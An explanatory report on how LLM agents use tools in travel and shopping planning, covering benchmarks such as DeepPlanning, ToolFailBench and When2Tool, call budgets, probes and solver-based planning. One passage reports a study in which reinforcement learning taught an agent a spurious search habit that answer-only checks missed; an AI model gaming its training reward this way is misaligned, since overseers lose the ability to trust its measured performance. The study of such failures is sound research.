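Claude Opus 4.5 wrote much better plans with slightly fewer tool calls when reasoning was turned on. Its composite score rose by 12 points, while its average number of calls fell from 79.5 to 72.9 and its turns from 16.9 to 12.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model planned its searches better and wasted fewer on trial and error. The result is weak evidence that making fewer calls helps, because the number fell by only 8%, but it is better evidence that a model can improve a great deal without looking more things up.

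A gain of 12 points is too large to be chance. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs of small Qwen models on DeepPlanning's travel tasks. It treats a difference between two four-run averages as meaningful only if it exceeds about 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also averaged four runs, over more tasks, so the threshold for their results is probably no higher.

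In January, Zhang and colleagues wrote that reasoning models consistently beat their counterparts without reasoning. But Qwen3.5-Plus's composite score was 5.4 points lower with reasoning on. TREK has another possible exception, because the reasoning model did worse in its only comparable pair, though the two models also differed in version.

### One call at a time or several at once

According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 tends to bundle several tool calls into one turn when gathering information, while GPT-5.2 works step by step and takes nearly ten times as many turns. They report that GPT-5.2 does better by 12.7%, which presumably means 12.7 points on the composite score. They describe this as a trade-off between efficient parallel searching and thorough sequential checking.

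Working step by step helps because the agent can base each query on the last result. If it learns that the museum is closed, it can immediately look for something else nearby, without first wasting calls on ten journeys to and from the museum.

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 and may simply be better at planning, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if GPT-5.2 bundled its calls. Claude Opus 4.5's plans improved when it used reasoning, and its calls per turn also rose, from 4.7 to 5.8.

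*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested bundling more directly, by having GPT-6 Astra control a robot on 200 tasks in three ways. In two of them, the model called tools to move the robot. It either received camera images after every move or had to request them. In the third, it wrote code, which can carry out several actions before the model has to run again. The last two columns cover only the 131 tasks that all three methods solved:

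| Method | Success rate | Times the model ran per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, images after every move | 83.0% | 19.9 | 1.07 million |
| Tools, images on request | 68.5% | 22.8 | 1.07 million |
| Code | 94.0% | 7.4 | 222,000 |

The model succeeded more often with code than with images after every move, and it ran less than half as many times. But much of the difference in success may come from the limit on how many times the model could run. With images, 25 of the 34 failures came from reaching that limit. If a higher limit had turned all 25 into successes, the success rate with images would have been 95.5%, slightly above the rate with code.

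Unlike a robot, which can knock something over, a trip planner changes nothing when it searches for trains. Bundling its queries should be safest when they don't depend on each other, such as when it looks up the opening hours of five sights the user has already chosen. Bundling is riskier when one result could make the other queries pointless.

### Changing the limit on calls

A better way to find out whether extra calls help is to take one model and change how many calls it may make. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, did this with agents that search the web. They used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent had two tools, one that ran a search and one that read a page, and the researchers set a limit for each. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

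| Limit per tool | Calls made per question | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 15.1 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 15.6 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

Without tools, the model answered 6.3% of the questions correctly, so the first eight or nine calls added 4 percentage points. When the limit rose from 10 to 30, the agent made 78% more calls and gained only 0.2 points.

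Raising the limit to 100 added another 2.1 points but only half a call per question. This small increase in calls seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, and the researchers report an uncertainty of 1.2 points for the last result. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent left most of the extra calls unused because it either treated its answer as good enough or got stuck.

They then added a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 10, this raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the original agent achieved with a limit of 100. The agent made 9.6 calls per question, one more than before. With a limit of 100, the note raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved with the note, by 1.8 and 1.0 points.

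Extra calls were more useful when the agent used them for new attempts. Liu and colleagues built a system that plans its searches, checks each proposed answer against the question, and changes direction if the answer doesn't fit. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6% when it used its remaining calls to start again and a language model chose among the verified answers. On a Chinese set of search questions, the same change raised the score from 39.1% to 46.0%.

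Other studies of search and question answering also found that accuracy levels off, though at different points. In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), which covers fields such as finance and biology, GLM-4.5's accuracy generally rose with the number of calls but stopped improving after eight, and redundant results from further calls sometimes reduced it. *ReTool-Video* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about videos was stable between one and four calls and didn't rise steadily with longer chains of calls. The share of calls that succeeded tracked accuracy better than the number of calls did. If these studies grouped runs only by how many calls the agent chose to make, harder questions may explain part of the levelling off.

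None of these numbers is a sensible limit for a travel agent. A BrowseComp question has one answer, and a lucky search may find it at once. An agent that stopped after eight calls on the Nanjing trip would have to guess most of its facts. If returns also flatten for travel plans, they should flatten only after the agent has collected the facts the plan needs.

Choi and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent experiment in travel planning. On TravelPlanner, extra rounds of searching raised the success rate by 13 points. The agent searched again only when a checker found the existing facts inadequate, which may be why the extra calls helped it more than a higher limit helped the web search agent.

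### What a single call adds

*ToolGate* (2026) measured the effect of individual tool calls on agents that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Immediately before and after each call, the researchers made the agent choose an answer based on the information it had so far. Most calls had no immediate benefit. Calls that changed a wrong answer to a right one were about as common as calls that did the reverse.

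This method would undervalue many of the calls an agent makes when planning a trip. Looking up the coordinates of Nanjing South station doesn't improve the plan by itself, but the agent needs them to find the fare to the hotel. A plan also needs many facts before it works, so most useful calls wouldn't fix a failing plan on their own.

Training can also make a model more selective about its tool calls. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rewarded a model for calls that returned evidence it needed and discouraged it from searching for the same thing twice. The model averaged 1.55 calls per question and scored 59.4 on search tasks. A version trained without those two parts of the reward averaged 5.36 calls and scored 34.6. However, the second version's training had collapsed, so its low score may have little to do with the extra calls.

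### Tasks that require more steps

Agents do worse as tasks get longer. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast on DeepPlanning, and all three models' composite scores fell as trips lengthened from two days to seven. A longer trip requires more searching and has more places where one mistake can disrupt a later day.

Scores also fell in the shopping tasks, where difficulty comes from rules that link the items. The second level adds conditions such as price ranges, and the third adds coupon timing. An agent may need a few more calls to check a coupon, but most of the added difficulty is in finding the cheapest combination of products.

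Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, measured the effect of longer sequences in office work, using a benchmark of 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars, finance and customer service. They count the turns a task requires, not the turns an agent takes. For example, listing a customer's orders from the past 30 days requires two turns and three calls, because the agent looks up the customer and today's date in the first turn and requests the orders in the second.

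Claude Opus 4.5 handled 82.3% of the one-turn scenarios correctly but only 51.2% of those with seven turns. If the decline was steady, each additional turn lowered its success rate by about 8% in relative terms. The number of available tools mattered less: its success rate fell from 78.2% with one tool to 62.3% with seven.

The decline would have been much steeper if errors on each turn were independent. With an 82.3% chance of getting each turn right, the model would complete all seven only 26% of the time. Some of its failures on the one-turn scenarios must therefore come from mistakes that happen once per task rather than once per turn, such as misreading the request or writing a poor final answer.

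The benchmark may also exaggerate the effect of length. Most scenarios require one to three turns, so the seven-turn figure probably depends on few cases. An agent's calls have to match a reference sequence, and a longer sequence creates more chances for harmless differences to count as errors. Calendar scenarios were the hardest for every model, and if they also tend to need more turns, part of the decline is due to the type of task rather than its length.

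Naik and colleagues' results are consistent with GPT-5.2's high score on DeepPlanning. Tasks that require many turns are harder, but an agent may still do better on a given task by taking more turns than the minimum.

They also classified the errors and found that agents made both too few calls and too many. Missing calls accounted for 46–48% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, and repeated calls for 21–22%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 36–39% and 30–32%. A higher call limit might help if the agent used the extra calls to look up what it had missed, but it would also allow the agent to repeat more calls.

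In another experiment, Naik and colleagues had a second model review every proposed call. The reviewer looked for missing or invalid inputs, skipped tools and redundant calls, and sent its objections back to the agent. With this review, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. The three checks ran together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from adding missing calls.

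### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed DeepPlanning runs (80 travel, 60 shopping) by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, and sorted the errors into three groups.

The first group covers failures to gather or use information. Sometimes the agent skipped a search, as it often did for journeys, or called a tool with malformed inputs, such as coordinates with the wrong precision. At other times it retrieved the right fact but later misstated it. A plan might list a price as 150 yuan when the tool had returned 100.

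In the second group, the agent had the correct information but made a choice that violated a constraint. Some choices violated explicit constraints, such as a request for a three-star hotel. Violations of implicit constraints were a major problem in travel, with 86 errors compared with 21 in shopping. In one example, the agent tried to book a flight for four people when only two tickets were left.

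Failures of the whole plan were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. Activities overlapped, one day didn't lead properly into the next, or the agent missed the cheapest combination of products and coupons. The travel count exceeds the 80 runs because one run can contain several errors.

More searching would fix a skipped query, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already seen there were only two tickets, or one choosing between coupons whose terms it already knew. This fits the estimate from TravelPlanner and WorldTravel that planning causes more failures than fact-gathering. The kinds of failure can overlap, though. If the agent never looks up a journey and its next two visits clash, a reader could reasonably call the result either a skipped search or a failure of the whole plan.

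The runs also come from one model, which made about 73 calls per task. A weaker model that stopped searching after ten calls would probably have far more errors in the first group, and extra calls would help it more.

### Scores since January 2026

The best travel result on DeepPlanning rose from 35.0% of plans fully correct in January 2026 to 61.5% in March, when Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6. The travel scores of the older models stayed the same, but after the corrections to the shopping tasks, their shopping scores moved in both directions:

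| Model | Travel plans fully correct | Shopping carts fully correct, January | Shopping carts fully correct, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | not tested | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 54.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 22.7% | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9% | 51.7% | 61.6% |

In travel, Claude Opus 4.6 produced perfect plans far more often than GPT-5.2 because its errors were concentrated in fewer plans. Its composite score was slightly lower, at 83.2 compared with 85.8, but that difference is small enough to be noise.

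The commonsense scores can be used to estimate how many of the eight groups of checks a faulty plan failed. GPT-5.2 scored 88.5, so its plans failed 0.92 groups on average. Since 65% of its plans had some fault, that is about 1.4 groups per faulty plan. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.1, so its plans failed 1.11 groups on average, but only 38.5% of them were faulty, which is about 2.9 groups per faulty plan.

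Many of the plans that GPT-5.2 got wrong, despite making 224 tool calls per task, were therefore close to correct. Fixing one or two mistakes in each would have raised its full-plan success rate substantially. The leaderboard doesn't list the number of tool calls, so we can't tell from it whether Claude Opus 4.6 did better by searching more or by making better use of what it found.

The March leaderboard is old for this field, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score well above 61.5%. The model card for Qwen3.8, which Qwen released in August 2026, compares it with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 31 benchmarks, but DeepPlanning isn't one of them.

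In a more recent test on a different set of tasks, TREK found in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent for 6.6%. Each of these requests has a verified solution, so a perfect score is possible. The figures can't be compared directly with DeepPlanning's, because TREK also checks whether a plan meets needs the traveller hasn't stated, such as the facilities a family with young children would want.

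GPT-5.6 met those unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. TREK assigns a fixed list of facilities to each type of traveller, so an agent can fail by making a reasonable but different guess about what a family needs. An agent could look up every hotel's facilities and still choose the wrong hotel if it didn't realise which facilities mattered.

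## Can a model tell when it needs to look something up?

An agent can misjudge its own memory in two ways. It can answer from memory when it needed a query, or it can query something it already knew. In general, a query is worth making when

(e_m − e_t) × L > c

Here e_m is the chance that the model's memory of the fact is wrong, and e_t is the chance that its answer is still wrong after the query. L is the loss from a wrong answer, and c is the money and waiting time the query takes. For the number of seats left on the 06:19 to Nanjing, e_m is large and e_t is close to zero, so the agent should query. For the capital of France, both are close to zero and the query achieves nothing. If e_t is larger than e_m, the query does harm even when c is zero.

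The agent has to decide before it sees the result, so it needs a good estimate of e_m.

### Skipped calls and needless calls

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests both mistakes with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model has to call a tool, and the result is designed to contradict a value the model has probably memorised. For example, the tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. The other 250 questions come with the same tools but ask for general knowledge, such as definitions, which the model should give without calling a tool.

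These are the results for six of the 19 models. Clean tool use means that the model called the right tool and reported its result faithfully:

| Model | Called a tool when it needed one | Called a tool when it didn't | Clean tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 1% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 78% | 63% |
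| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 98% | 47% |

Each of the 19 models skipped between 12% and 29% of the calls it needed to make. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often made the call and then ignored the result.

Llama-3.1-70B called tools about as often when it didn't need them as when it did. Size doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large and made no needless calls. The 17 models outside the Llama family made needless calls on fewer than 2% of the general questions.

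That low rate is less impressive because the instructions nearly spell out when to call a tool. Under the finance prompt, the model must call a tool for any specific price, ratio or rate, and answer "explain X" questions directly. A model can follow that rule without judging its own memory. The same prompt makes the skipped calls more surprising, because it also forbids answering questions about specific figures from memory.

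Some of the skips may not have been decisions not to call the tool, though. Soni counted refusals and malformed calls as skips, and capped every output at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning models before they made the call.

The tool returns invented values, so a model might reasonably treat a share price as suspect if it is a third higher than the one it memorised, and in real use we might want the model to check. But Soni's prompt declares the tool's value to be "ground truth", so a model that reported its memorised price broke its instructions. The invented values also can't explain the skipped calls, because a model that skips the call never receives the value.

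### Three kinds of need

Whether a model can judge its own limits is easier to test when the questions range from trivial to impossible. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built such a test, called When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and with easy, medium and hard tasks, and covers three reasons for needing a tool:

| What the model has to judge | Easy task | Hard task |
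|---|---|---|
| Can it compute this? | 20 + 20 | Multiply two numbers in the billions or trillions |
| Does it know this? | The year of the Moon landing | The year of a treaty that the researchers invented |
| Can it carry out the steps reliably? | Do two meetings overlap? | Find a free hour among 15 meetings |

Without tools, the six Qwen and Llama models tested solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones. When the models had tools but no advice about when to use them, they called them far too often. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

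Sun and colleagues first tried to fix this with instructions. Telling models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, but the models often skipped calls they needed. Qwen3-14B made 54% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, making 22% fewer calls with slightly higher accuracy. But when the researchers asked that model to reason about whether it needed a tool, it described tool calls without making them, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

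### Reading the need from inside the model

As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sun and colleagues recorded whether each model could answer 900 training questions without tools, then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the result from the hidden states:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of hidden-state values at the end of the question, w and b are numbers fitted to the training questions, and σ converts the total into p, the estimated probability that the model needs a tool. Given one new question that the model couldn't answer alone and one that it could, the probe gave the first a higher p between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

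The remedy uses this estimate to start the model's reply. If p is below a chosen threshold, the software begins the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with a sentence saying that the model needs one. The model then continues from there and can still change course. The probe adds less than a millisecond. These are the average changes across the six models, compared with no advice, on the 15 environments whose tasks have a single step:

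| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 points | −1.9 points |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −11.1 points |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |

The probe removed 38% of the calls, about as many as the warning about expense, but the average loss in accuracy was a fifth as large. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points with the probe, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.

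The probe also did better than asking the model. Steering Qwen3-4B with the probe gave 90.4% accuracy at about 0.76 tool calls per task. Asking the model whether it could solve each task without tools, then steering it by its answer, gave 87.1%. The difference is modest, and the probe had the advantage of learning from 900 labelled examples.

"Already know" in the paper's title is a bit strong. A question with two twelve-digit numbers looks hard, and the probe may be detecting that appearance rather than any information the model has about its own abilities. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled this out. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the same probe ranked pairs correctly only 67–80% of the time, which suggests the artificial tasks were easier to sort.

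Steering still saved many searches on some of those sets. Qwen3-4B made half as many searches on the HotpotQA set, while its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a gain of seven questions out of 250. On Natural Questions, steering saved only 6% of searches and accuracy fell by about the same amount. Both figures come from the best of several thresholds, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

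### When tools make answers worse

Always calling a tool would avoid the problem only if tools never did harm. Three studies each compared models' performance with and without tools. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave Qwen3-8B web search, a code interpreter and a file reader. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, had GPT-4o answer questions about events and write replies for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, tested GPT-4o-mini on mathematics and on facts that change.

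| Task | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step research (GAIA) | Qwen3-8B | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 39.9% |
| Events (Event-QA) | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Persuasive replies (ChangeMyView) | GPT-4o | 70% | 40% |
| Changing facts (FreshQA) | GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 56% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 73.0% | 54.5% |

Tools raised the score when the task was to find information, and lowered it when the task was mostly reasoning or writing. The loss on GPQA is only ten questions out of 198, but the larger Qwen3-32B also lost 6.5 points there.

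Żywot and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one case, the model recalled the right value of an identifier, but a search returned a wrong one, which the code interpreter used to calculate a wrong answer. In other cases, the searches found nothing, and the model output that it had too little information, although it could have answered correctly from memory. Supplied text can mislead a planner in a similar way. In TP-RAG, travellers' routes led the models to name more places that weren't on the candidate list.

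On mathematics problems, access to tools did not by itself lower scores. GPT-4o averaged 0.27 calls per problem and scored almost the same with tools as without them. GPT-4o-mini had the same tools but averaged 2.55 calls and scored 18.5 points lower than it did without them. Qian and colleagues report that common errors included rerunning failed code without fixing it.

The drop in score on ChangeMyView deserves less weight because Ghoshal and Al-Bustami marked a reply as correct if enough of its words matched a human-written reply. They told the version with search to answer succinctly and name its sources, which would tend to reduce the overlap, so a more persuasive reply could easily have scored lower.

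Their results on delay are more useful. Tools raised the average time per Event-QA question from about 8 seconds to 317. They also raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, or one more right answer for every five questions, so each extra right answer took about 26 more minutes. The final figures come from only 40 questions, and the system also spent time planning and replanning, so searching caused only part of the delay. Żywot and colleagues' Qwen3-8B took 22 seconds per question with tools and 2 seconds without.

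### Tool overuse

Qian and colleagues call it tool overuse when a model uses a tool for a question it could have answered correctly alone. They measure it as

O = α × β

where α is the share of questions the model can answer without tools, and β is the share of those on which it uses a tool anyway. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate of 66%. Since it could solve about 82% of the problems alone, it must have used a tool on about four-fifths of those.

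This definition is a little too strict, because it depends on knowing afterwards that the answer from memory was right. If a model has 90% confidence in a museum's opening time, checking is sensible, yet the definition would count the check as overuse nine times out of ten. For a travel plan, a better test is whether the model could have had enough confidence beforehand to skip the query.

Qian and colleagues also found the opposite error. In one group of tasks, the user's request left out two to four important details that the model could ask about, but GPT-4o asked an average of only 1.2 questions. A model that does this could plan a family holiday without asking how old the children are.

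### Training a model to be selective

Qian and colleagues taught this distinction with training examples that mix steps answerable from memory with steps that need a tool. In their example, someone who wants to know about the newest chip from Tim Cook's company can remember that the company is Apple but has to search for the chip. GPT-4o split each training question into steps, worked through them, and wrote a reason at each step for using a tool or not. Five Llama and Mistral models then learned to imitate these solutions.

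The trained models made 24% fewer calls on average than the original models did with tools, and scored 37% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative. The largest gains came on requests with missing details, where three of the five models asked the user noticeably more questions than before, so the training did more than suppress calls. But Mistral Small's accuracy on mathematics fell from 76% to 70%.

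Imitation worked less well for Sun and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on examples of answering directly when it could manage without tools and using them otherwise. Training on 900 examples raised accuracy by 2 points but hardly changed the number of tool calls, and after training on 6,000 the model made slightly more calls than before. SMART may have done better because its examples included written reasons, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

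Reinforcement learning can make needless tool calls more common if it rewards only the final answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems. They put an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web index number, in front of every factual question. After training, the agent searched the web on 40% of school mathematics problems with the tag and 1% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem.

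The agent formed this habit only for search, which it had learned to use well. Similar tags on the mathematics problems in training did little to make it run code on factual questions, probably because it had improved little at mathematics.

Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by charging for each needless call:

reward = r − 0.5 × u

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the number of calls that another model, GPT-5 Nano, classified as unnecessary. The agent then searched on only 0.2% of the tagged problems and answered 92.8% of them correctly.

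Other methods measure whether a model needs a tool by having it try without one. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to work on images, compares eight attempts at each problem. The reward for an optional tool is the success rate of the attempts that used it minus the success rate of those that didn't. If five of six attempts with the tool are right and one of two without it, the reward is 5/6 − 1/2, or 1/3. *ToolVision* (2026) samples sixteen answers with tools switched off to find questions that a model answers unreliably. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from memory.

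### What changes when the answer is a plan

One wrong fact can make a whole plan fail, so L, the loss from an error, is much larger in planning than in answering a single question. If a failed plan is as bad as making 100 tool calls, and a looked-up fact is always right, then a lookup is worthwhile whenever the model is less than 99% sure. Methods that trade a little accuracy for fewer calls may suit a search assistant, but a planner should set its confidence threshold high enough that it rarely skips a lookup.

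ToolFailBench's skip rates can't apply directly to planning agents. The Nanjing plan needs about 25 queries, and an agent that had a 12% chance of skipping each one, independently, would make all of them in only 4% of runs. If every DeepPlanning travel task took 25 queries and skipping any one made the plan fail, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 61.5% would imply a skip rate below 2%. Its rate may be lower because it is more capable than most of the models Soni tested, and because an agent working in a loop can notice a missing fare while it writes the plan and go back for it.

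The part of When2Tool closest to planning is a set of 450 three-step tasks in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Llama-3.3-70B made almost two calls per task on the single-step questions, but only 2.2 per task on these, and solved 62.4%. With the probe, it made 82% more calls and solved 80.3%. Much of that gain didn't require the probe, because telling the model that tool use was mandatory raised its success rate to 77.8%. With the probe, Qwen3-4B made only a quarter as many calls and solved slightly more tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that overuses tools on single-step questions will also overuse them on multi-step tasks.

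Penalties for needless calls are riskier in planning. With Yang and colleagues' reward, a correct answer would lose its reward if the judge wrongly marked two calls as unnecessary. That is unlikely on a mathematics problem but quite possible among 25 queries, some of which, such as finding a station's coordinates, look pointless on their own. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models on multi-step tasks, instead penalises calls that exceed the number in a reference solution by more than a set margin. For a trip, that margin would have to be large enough for the agent to compare alternatives.

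Many travel facts, such as prices, seat availability and closing days, can change, so a developer can tell the agent always to look them up. The model then doesn't have to judge whether its memory is reliable. But a planner also has to identify each question itself, which Claude Opus 4.5 often failed to do for journeys in DeepPlanning. ToolFailBench and When2Tool don't test this ability, because both supply the question.

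## Once the facts are in hand, does the model still need tools to calculate and check?

Suppose a traveller has a 10:00 entry slot at a museum and must first leave a suitcase at their hotel. The agent has looked up two trains and two hotels, and every fact is right. The early train arrives at 08:00 and costs 90 yuan. The late train arrives at 09:15 and costs 60 yuan. The suburban hotel costs 300 yuan and adds 75 minutes of driving between the station and the museum. The central hotel costs 400 yuan and adds 25 minutes.

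| Train | Hotel | Arrival at the museum | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Suburban | 10:30 | 360 yuan |
| Early | Suburban | 09:15 | 390 yuan |
| Late | Central | 09:40 | 460 yuan |
| Early | Central | 08:25 | 490 yuan |

The cheapest train and the cheapest hotel together make the traveller half an hour late. Either one could work if the other were changed, so rechecking the facts about each wouldn't reveal the problem.

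Four combinations are easy to compare. With ten trains in each direction, twenty hotels and three meals at different restaurants from a list of fifteen, there are 10 × 10 × 20 × 15 × 14 × 13, or about 5.5 million, possible combinations. A single conflict rules out a combination, however good the rest is.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowing what a plan needs from assembling the pieces so that they don't interfere with each other. A model can list everything a wedding involves without producing a schedule anyone could follow. Models guessed workable plans more often when the researchers removed interactions between actions from the test problems.

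Reasoning models from 2024 had the same difficulty. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 all the facts for TravelPlanner, and it succeeded on only 15.6% of requests. They also blanked out parts of the prompt for several models to measure how much each part affected the plan. On a scale where 100 means one part dominates, the constraints scored below 25 for every model. The influence of the user's request also faded in later steps of the plan, which may be one reason longer trips fail more often.

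### Rejecting plans until one passes

In the LLM-Modulo design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, the language model suggests plans and ordinary programs check them:

1. The model reads the request and writes a plan.
2. A language model converts the plan into a format that the checking programs, called critics, can read.
3. Each critic tests one kind of constraint, such as the budget or the timetable.
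4. If any critic finds a fault, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every critic that tests a hard constraint accepts the plan, or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

A critic can reject the plan, list its faults, or suggest a change. In the museum example, the timetable critic would report an arrival at 10:30. The model might then switch to the central hotel. The critics would accept the new plan at 460 yuan, and the traveller would not learn that 390 yuan was enough.

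Any plan that passes is valid by the rules in the critics. Whether a valid plan ever appears depends on the model's suggestions.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, with the facts supplied and a limit of ten rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. The researchers built the critics from the benchmark's own constraints, so the critics tested exactly what the scoring would test. A real travel agent wouldn't have that advantage, since nobody gives an agent a complete list of what a customer will object to.

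Even with this help, GPT-4-Turbo failed on almost 80% of the requests. One likely reason is that repairing one fault can create another. Gundawar and colleagues note that a new hotel also changes the transport and the total cost, and the critics for budget, room type and validity of information found faults most often. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the success rate was 2.8% with only the commonsense critics and 1.6% with only the critics for the user's stated conditions. These rates differ by only a few requests, so they are weak evidence of which critics matter most.

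### Handing the search to a solver

A solver can search through the combinations itself. For the museum example, it needs the arrival time a_t and cost c_t of each train t, and the driving time r_h and cost c_h for each hotel h. The task is then to choose t and h so that

a_t + r_h ≤ 10:00

and c_t + c_h is as small as possible. The solver would return the early train and the suburban hotel.

Few travellers would write their request this way. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had a language model do the translation:

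1. The model turns the request into a list of steps in plain language, such as "the first journey is on day one and the last is on day three".
2. The model converts each step into code that retrieves the flights, hotels and other data and states the constraints.
3. The code runs the solver.
4. The model puts the solver's answer into ordinary language.

These are the success rates that Hao and colleagues report for TravelPlanner, with their own system in the last two rows:

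| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, facts supplied | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, facts supplied | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo with GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo with o1-preview | 65% |
| Solver with Mistral Large | 66.7% |
| Solver with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% |

On the 1,000 test requests, the version with Claude 3 Opus reached 93.9%. GPT-4, which wrote valid plans for fewer than 5% of requests, could describe nearly all the requests correctly to a solver.

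But Hao and colleagues had already done much of the work by writing the prompts, which contained three example requests with handwritten steps, and handwritten code for almost every kind of step. They designed the prompts around TravelPlanner's fixed set of constraints and tuned them on its training requests. Choi and colleagues object that this approach depends on knowing the benchmark's rules beforehand, whereas a real-world agent would have to discover them.

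The system could adapt to some new rules, but somebody had to write them down first. The model could encode constraints such as non-stop flights or particular airlines from a few lines of description, without new examples. It was also tested on four other kinds of task, including warehouse work and finding the shortest tour of several places, with 25 cases of each. Given one travel example and a short description of the task, it found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases.

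The solver's guarantee also covers only the code it receives. The version with Claude 3 Opus delivered a plan for 96.1% of validation requests, but a correct plan for only 93.3%. So in about five of the 180 requests, the plan met every constraint in the code but still broke a rule. The calculation was usually quick, averaging 38 seconds for the solved validation requests, excluding one slow case. Only 1.3% of all requests reached the 30-minute limit.

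A solver is especially useful when a request is impossible, because it can identify which constraints clash. In one example, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the language model searched for other destinations and suggested one. Hao and colleagues tested the system on 39 impossible requests, with a simulated user who agreed to every suggestion. It reached a workable plan in 89.7% of cases, compared with 25.6% without the solver. Part of the difference may come from extra attempts, because the version without the solver had one round of suggestions instead of ten.

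### When the agent has to discover the rules

ATLAS, the system in which Choi and colleagues combined checking with extra searches, has to find both the facts and the constraints. It divides the work among five agents. One of them lists the constraints, including those that appear only in the search results, such as a hotel's minimum stay. All five agents are language models, so no conventional program checks the plan.

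The extra searches raised the system's success rate on the validation requests to 44.4%, but they seem to have helped only because the agents also had a list of constraints. Without the agent that writes the list, the rate fell to 30.0%, about the same as with checking but no extra searches. On the 1,000 test requests, the full system reached 35.0%.

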